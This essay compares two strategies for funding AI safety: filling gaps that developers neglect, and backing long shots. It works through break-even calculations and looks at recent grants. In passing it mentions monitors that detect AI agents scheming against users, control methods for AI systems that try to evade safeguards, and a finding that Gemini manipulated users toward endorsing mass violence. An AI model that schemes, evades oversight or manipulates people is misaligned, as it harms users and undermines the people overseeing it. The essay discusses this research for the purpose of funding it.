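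OpenAI did become that important, but this doesn't show that the grant succeeded, because a funder can pick the right long shot and still add nothing to it. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* notes that it is hard to tell what difference any board member made. According to another passage, Sam Altman welcomed Open Philanthropy's involvement but would not have minded a refusal, which suggests that OpenAI could have managed without the money. Nine years later, it is still unclear whether the grant did good, or whether it did harm by helping a developer grow.

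### The case for putting gaps first

In 2016, almost any competent AI safety project was short of money, so funders had little need to ask who else would pay for it. External funders now expect to give about $1.85 billion in a year, and developers run large safety teams, so a promising technical project may get money from someone else. But an investigation of a developer's board still has few possible funders, and the developer is unlikely to be one of them.

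A gap is also easier to identify than a future success. A funder can read what developers have published, ask other funders about their plans and look again in two years. The forecast that developers would neglect multi-agent safety turned out wrong, but anyone watching could correct it within two years. A long shot may take decades to succeed or fail. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at old forecasts about events at least ten years away to find out how far to trust such predictions. He learned little, partly because many of them were too vague to judge.

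Funders may not have decades to wait for results. Coefficient Giving attributes its rapid growth in 2026 partly to the possibility that AI will transform the world within a few years. If that is right, projects that need 15 years to produce results, as some of philanthropy's greatest successes did, become less attractive, while watchdogs and evaluators can produce something useful this year.

### Where the two approaches differ

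The case for filling a gap depends on who else would pay for the work, while the case for backing long shots depends on whether a few grants will account for most of the good. A project can score high on both, on one or on neither.

Developers already pay for some work with fairly predictable benefits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, including Apollo Research, which was building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users. Outside funders would add little by paying for a very similar monitor. The table lists this example alongside others.

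| | Fairly predictable benefit | Small chance of a very large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers likely to pay | A monitor that detects scheming by AI agents | An attempt to explain completely how a frontier model reasons |
| Developers unlikely to pay | A second evaluator that repeats tests of a developer's model | MIRI's mathematical theory; a watchdog's campaign for a law that lets officials block unsafe models |

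The watchdog's campaign is a long shot because most such campaigns fail, as the Center for AI Policy's did. But a single law could affect every developer for decades. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current statement of the approach, lists a similar confrontational campaign as a success. Coefficient Giving paid animal-welfare groups to pressure food companies, and more than 2,700 companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

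Supporters of either approach could fund MIRI's theory or the campaign, and neither group would have much reason to fund another monitor. They would disagree about the repeated tests, which fill a gap but will never be transformative, and about the attempt to explain a model completely, which is a long shot that developers may fund themselves. A funder needs to choose a main rationale only for these mixed cases.

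The two approaches may also call for different treatment of conflicts of interest. Karnofsky didn't want to give these conflicts too much weight, because the people with the best ideas might be the grantmakers' friends. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers and was engaged to the sister of one of them, Dario Amodei. Such ties may be tolerable when a funder is looking for a brilliant theorist, but they are much harder to accept when the grant pays for scrutiny of a developer, because the value of that scrutiny depends on its independence.

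### A worked comparison

Suppose two grants cost the same. The first pays to repeat a developer's safety tests. It has a 60% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 5% chance that someone else would have funded it anyway. If we ignore delay, the earlier formula gives it a value of 0.6 × 100 × 0.95, or 57 units.

The second grant pays for work on a new theory of safe AI that would be worth 10,000 units if it succeeded. There is a 10% chance that someone else would have funded it. If its chance of success is q, the grant adds an expected q × 10,000 × 0.9, or 9,000q, units. It matches the first grant's 57 units when q is 57 / 9,000, or about 0.63%.

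| Chance that the theory succeeds | What the grant adds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 |
| 0.3% | 27 |
| 0.63% | 57 |
| 1% | 90 |
| 3% | 270 |

A grant to fill a gap can still be useful when the funder has badly misjudged the gap. If the chance that someone else would have repeated the tests is 50% instead of 5%, the grant still adds 30 units. But if the funder thinks the theory has a 0.6% chance of success and the real chance is 0.1%, funding it adds only 9 units instead of 54.

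The break-even point also depends on when the theory arrives. If there is a 60% chance that it arrives too late to matter, it needs about a 1.6% chance of success to match the repeated tests. The figure of 10,000 units is also a guess. If a successful theory is worth only 2,000 units, it needs about a 3.2% chance of success, even if it arrives in time.

### Can anyone tell 0.6% from 0.1%?

The best evidence on grantmakers' forecasts is far from a test of this. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined 743 predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff had made about grants and later scored as true or false. Many concerned modest milestones, such as whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months. When staff gave an event a 10% chance or less, their average forecast was 6%, but 12% of those events happened.

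Overall, events happened about as often as staff forecast. The main exception was events they considered at least 90% likely, which happened just over half the time, though there were only eight of these.

But the staff weren't very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto used the Brier score, which squares the difference between each forecast and the outcome and averages the results, so a perfect forecaster scores zero. The staff scored 0.217, while someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The staff usually spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast, so more effort might have helped. They also generally scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better than they were.

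A grantmaker who looks for long shots needs this ability to sort good prospects from bad ones, at much lower probabilities, and it is slow to learn from experience. If a funder makes 100 grants with a 0.6% chance of success each, there is a 55% chance that all of them fail. If each has only a 0.1% chance, the figure is 90%, so 100 failures are more likely than not in either case. After 500 failures, the funder could be fairly confident that 0.6% was too high, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of every grant failing. Coefficient Giving's public lists show 226 AI safety grants for 2025, according to Manifund, and most were probably not such long shots.

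This uncertainty alone doesn't make the theory a worse choice. If the funder considers chances of 0.1% and 2% equally plausible, the average is 1.05%, and the grant adds about 95 units, which is still more than the repeated tests would add.

When a funder chooses among many long shots, reviewers' mistakes can make the approved grants worth much less than expected. Suppose that 100 proposals arrive, of which ten have a 0.6% chance of success and 90 have a 0.1% chance. The reviewers recognise 70% of the good ones but mistake 30% of the weak ones for good. They approve seven good proposals and 27 weak ones, with an average chance of success of about 0.2%. Each grant then adds about 18 units on average, not the 54 the reviewers expected. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts that this can be a practical reason to prefer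 a safer grant.

Paying in stages lowers the chance of success at which a long shot breaks even. Suppose the first stage of the theory costs a tenth of the full grant, and only a quarter of such projects pass it. If the funder stops funding those that fail, it spends on average about a third of the full grant on each project, so the break-even chance falls from 0.63% to about 0.2%. This works only if the projects that fail the first stage would have failed anyway. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it gave MIRI a small grant and increased it after the outside review.

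### Objections to putting gaps first

A project may lack funding because it is a bad idea. Karnofsky warned that a funder who likes what others ignore will tend to pick projects that others turned down for good reasons. A report that no developer would commission fills a gap even if it is worthless.

The reason developers neglect a project helps distinguish a gap from a long shot. If a developer avoids a project because the result could expose it to a lawsuit, its refusal is weak evidence about the project's quality. If the project would improve the developer's products and nobody there wants it, the funder should find out why. A good explanation for the neglect removes only one reason for doubt. The work still has to be important, and the applicant has to be able to do it.

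Funding a critic could also cause the funder or its other grantees to lose access to developers. Suppose a funder's other projects depend on developers' cooperation and are worth 400 units in total. If supporting a critic creates a 10% chance of losing a quarter of that value, the expected loss is 10 units, well below the value of a grant worth 57. If the chance is 60%, the expected loss is 60 units and the grant does more harm than good. Having one funder support critics and another support research done with developers would reduce this risk.

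Developers sometimes keep cooperating after unflattering research. FAR.AI found that Google's model Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge has since funded FAR.AI, so it may be inclined to present the group's work favourably. Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework tracked manipulation, so another company might have reacted worse.

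The same case shows how quickly a gap can change as developers' interests shift. Once Google had its own tests, outside money for a very similar test of Gemini would have added less. Founders Pledge instead addressed a related gap by paying FAR.AI to develop tests for the EU AI Office, which couldn't yet test for manipulation itself.

A gap may also have no good applicant. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff report that many critical gaps, such as the need for more specialised outside auditors, have attracted no good applications. They now look for people to start such projects, but this takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications, and they had to close a call for proposals to make room for it. If a small fund can't recruit founders to fill an important gap, it may do better to back an excellent long shot that already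 has a team.

A funder who only fills gaps could stay out of technical research for too long. In 2025, Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable. It said it was catching up and was glad that a smaller fund had been supporting this work in the meantime. Developers were also doing such research, so a funder who stayed away because of them might have made the same mistake.

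### What funders say and what they pay for

No large funder seems to rank grants only by whether developers would pay for the work. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* comes closest to treating the lack of developer funding as the main reason to give. Founders Pledge organised its grants in the first half of 2026 around two gaps: regulators' limited ability to test models and the fragility of public safety bodies. Its grants were small and practical, such as $100,000 for polling and press work to defend Britain's AI safety institutions.

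Coefficient Giving still describes its approach as hits-based, but the label fits only loosely, because it has no fixed preference for risky grants and expects many of them to perform about as well as it predicted. It argues that risky ideas are "structurally neglected" because funders compete for ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal. On this view, a funder willing to accept failure will keep finding gaps that others avoid. Its published criteria include neglect by "other funders" but don't single out developers. For AI safety, whether developers neglect an approach is now a separate and important question.

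Coefficient Giving's recent grants are mixed as well:

- The $160 million for Resolution is a large bet in a crowded field.
- Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. It pioneered methods for controlling AI systems that try to evade their safeguards, which developers have since begun to study.
- Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years for its public data and analysis.
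- An initial $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. This is probably the purest long shot of the four, and Coefficient Giving approved it 12 days after the first conversation.

The foundation chose to publicise these examples, so they may not be typical. But they show that a funder can call itself hits-based and still spend $68 million on filling a gap where the results are fairly predictable.

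Jaan Tallinn's priorities combine the two approaches in another way. Manifund lists speed limits for AI development, liability laws, off-switches and data centre certification among the measures he wants to support. Developers would have little reason to fund campaigns for most of these. Each is also unlikely to become law but would have a large effect if it did.

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the forum essay on displaced company spending, also takes a mixed position. It starts from what developers would do anyway but recommends long shots. It suggests supporting political advocacy and ways to verify treaties, and names ControlAI and MIRI as possible recipients.

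Other writers disagree more about the method or the timing. Effective altruism is a movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good with limited resources, and most of them follow the hits-based approach. *Hits or misses based giving* calls for them to change course significantly. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that small and individual donors should give quickly, before a large wave of new money changes which projects are neglected, and should start projects that the biggest funders won't. The author admits being less sure about what existing funders are doing.

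Some gaps also exist only because of who the main donor is. In its 2025 appeal to other donors, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend AI safety grants to them that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal grants. Some conservative policy groups, for example, might do good work but not suit that donor, and a European group may have more influence with European funding. The appeal gives no calculation for the estimate, but the reasoning is sound. A funder should check for gaps left by Coefficient Giving as well as by developers.

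### A decision procedure

A funder can use neglect to decide where to look, and expected benefit to decide what to fund:

1. Write down what success would look like, and by when. Coefficient Giving doesn't fund projects if it can't tell what success would be, and this is a sensible rule for long shots in particular.

2. Estimate the chance that a developer or another funder would pay within two years, and explain any neglect. If a commercial conflict or a lack of profit explains it, carry on. If nothing does, ask a specialist who has no connection to the applicant what is wrong with the idea.

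3. Work out the break-even chance of success. Divide what the best alternative grant would add by the value of success multiplied by the chance that nobody else would pay. It is easier to judge whether a project has at least a 3% chance than to invent an exact figure.

4. If the break-even chance is below about 5%, treat the project as a long shot. Pay in stages, and let someone with deep knowledge of the subject choose, because a committee's average score will tell the funder little at these odds. Subtract any likely harm if the project goes wrong, since a clumsy campaign can damage a good cause.

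5. Check whether the grant would put other grantees' access at risk, and whether the funder's own ties to a developer would make the result less credible.

6. Repeat the estimate of who else would pay just before each large payment.

A general funder with $10 million a year and no special expertise might begin with $6 million for filling important gaps where the benefits are fairly predictable, $3 million for long shots that developers also neglect, and $1 million for opportunities that come up during the year. It would fund a long shot in a crowded field only if the team could do something that developers' own researchers couldn't. The exact shares are a judgement, but they favour filling gaps because a funder with limited expertise is more likely to recognise a useful watchdog than a correct theory of intelligence.

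Coefficient Giving has the specialists to put more into long shots, but size isn't a good reason for small donors to avoid them. A donor who makes ten grants, each with a 0.6% chance of success, has only about a 6% chance of seeing any succeed. However, the world benefits from a success whoever paid for it, so the important number is how many good long shots all donors support together. A small donor who can judge theoretical work should use that ability to choose long shots to fund.

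The split should change as evidence comes in.

| What the funder learns | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Developers or other donors have begun to pay for many of the gaps it found | Stop funding those gaps and lower its confidence in finding others |
| A levy or public budget now pays for independent evaluation | Move that money to other gaps or to long shots |
| Long shots pass their first stage more often than expected | Put more into long shots, if the stage was a hard test |
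| An outside count finds very few successes among old long shots | Put less into long shots, allowing for those that need more time |
| Powerful AI looks several years further away | Consider theories and institutions that take longer to pay off |
| Gap grants attract no capable applicants | Pay for a search for founders, or fund better long shots |

Evidence about gaps will arrive sooner than evidence about long shots. Suppose a funder makes 40 grants and estimates for each a 5% chance that someone else would have paid for the work within two years. It should expect about two of the gaps to close for reasons unrelated to its grants. If 12 close this way, the true chance was probably nearer 30%, and a grant like the repeated tests adds about 42 units instead of 57. To find this out, the funder has to write down each forecast before making the grant and ask someone else to score it two years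 later.
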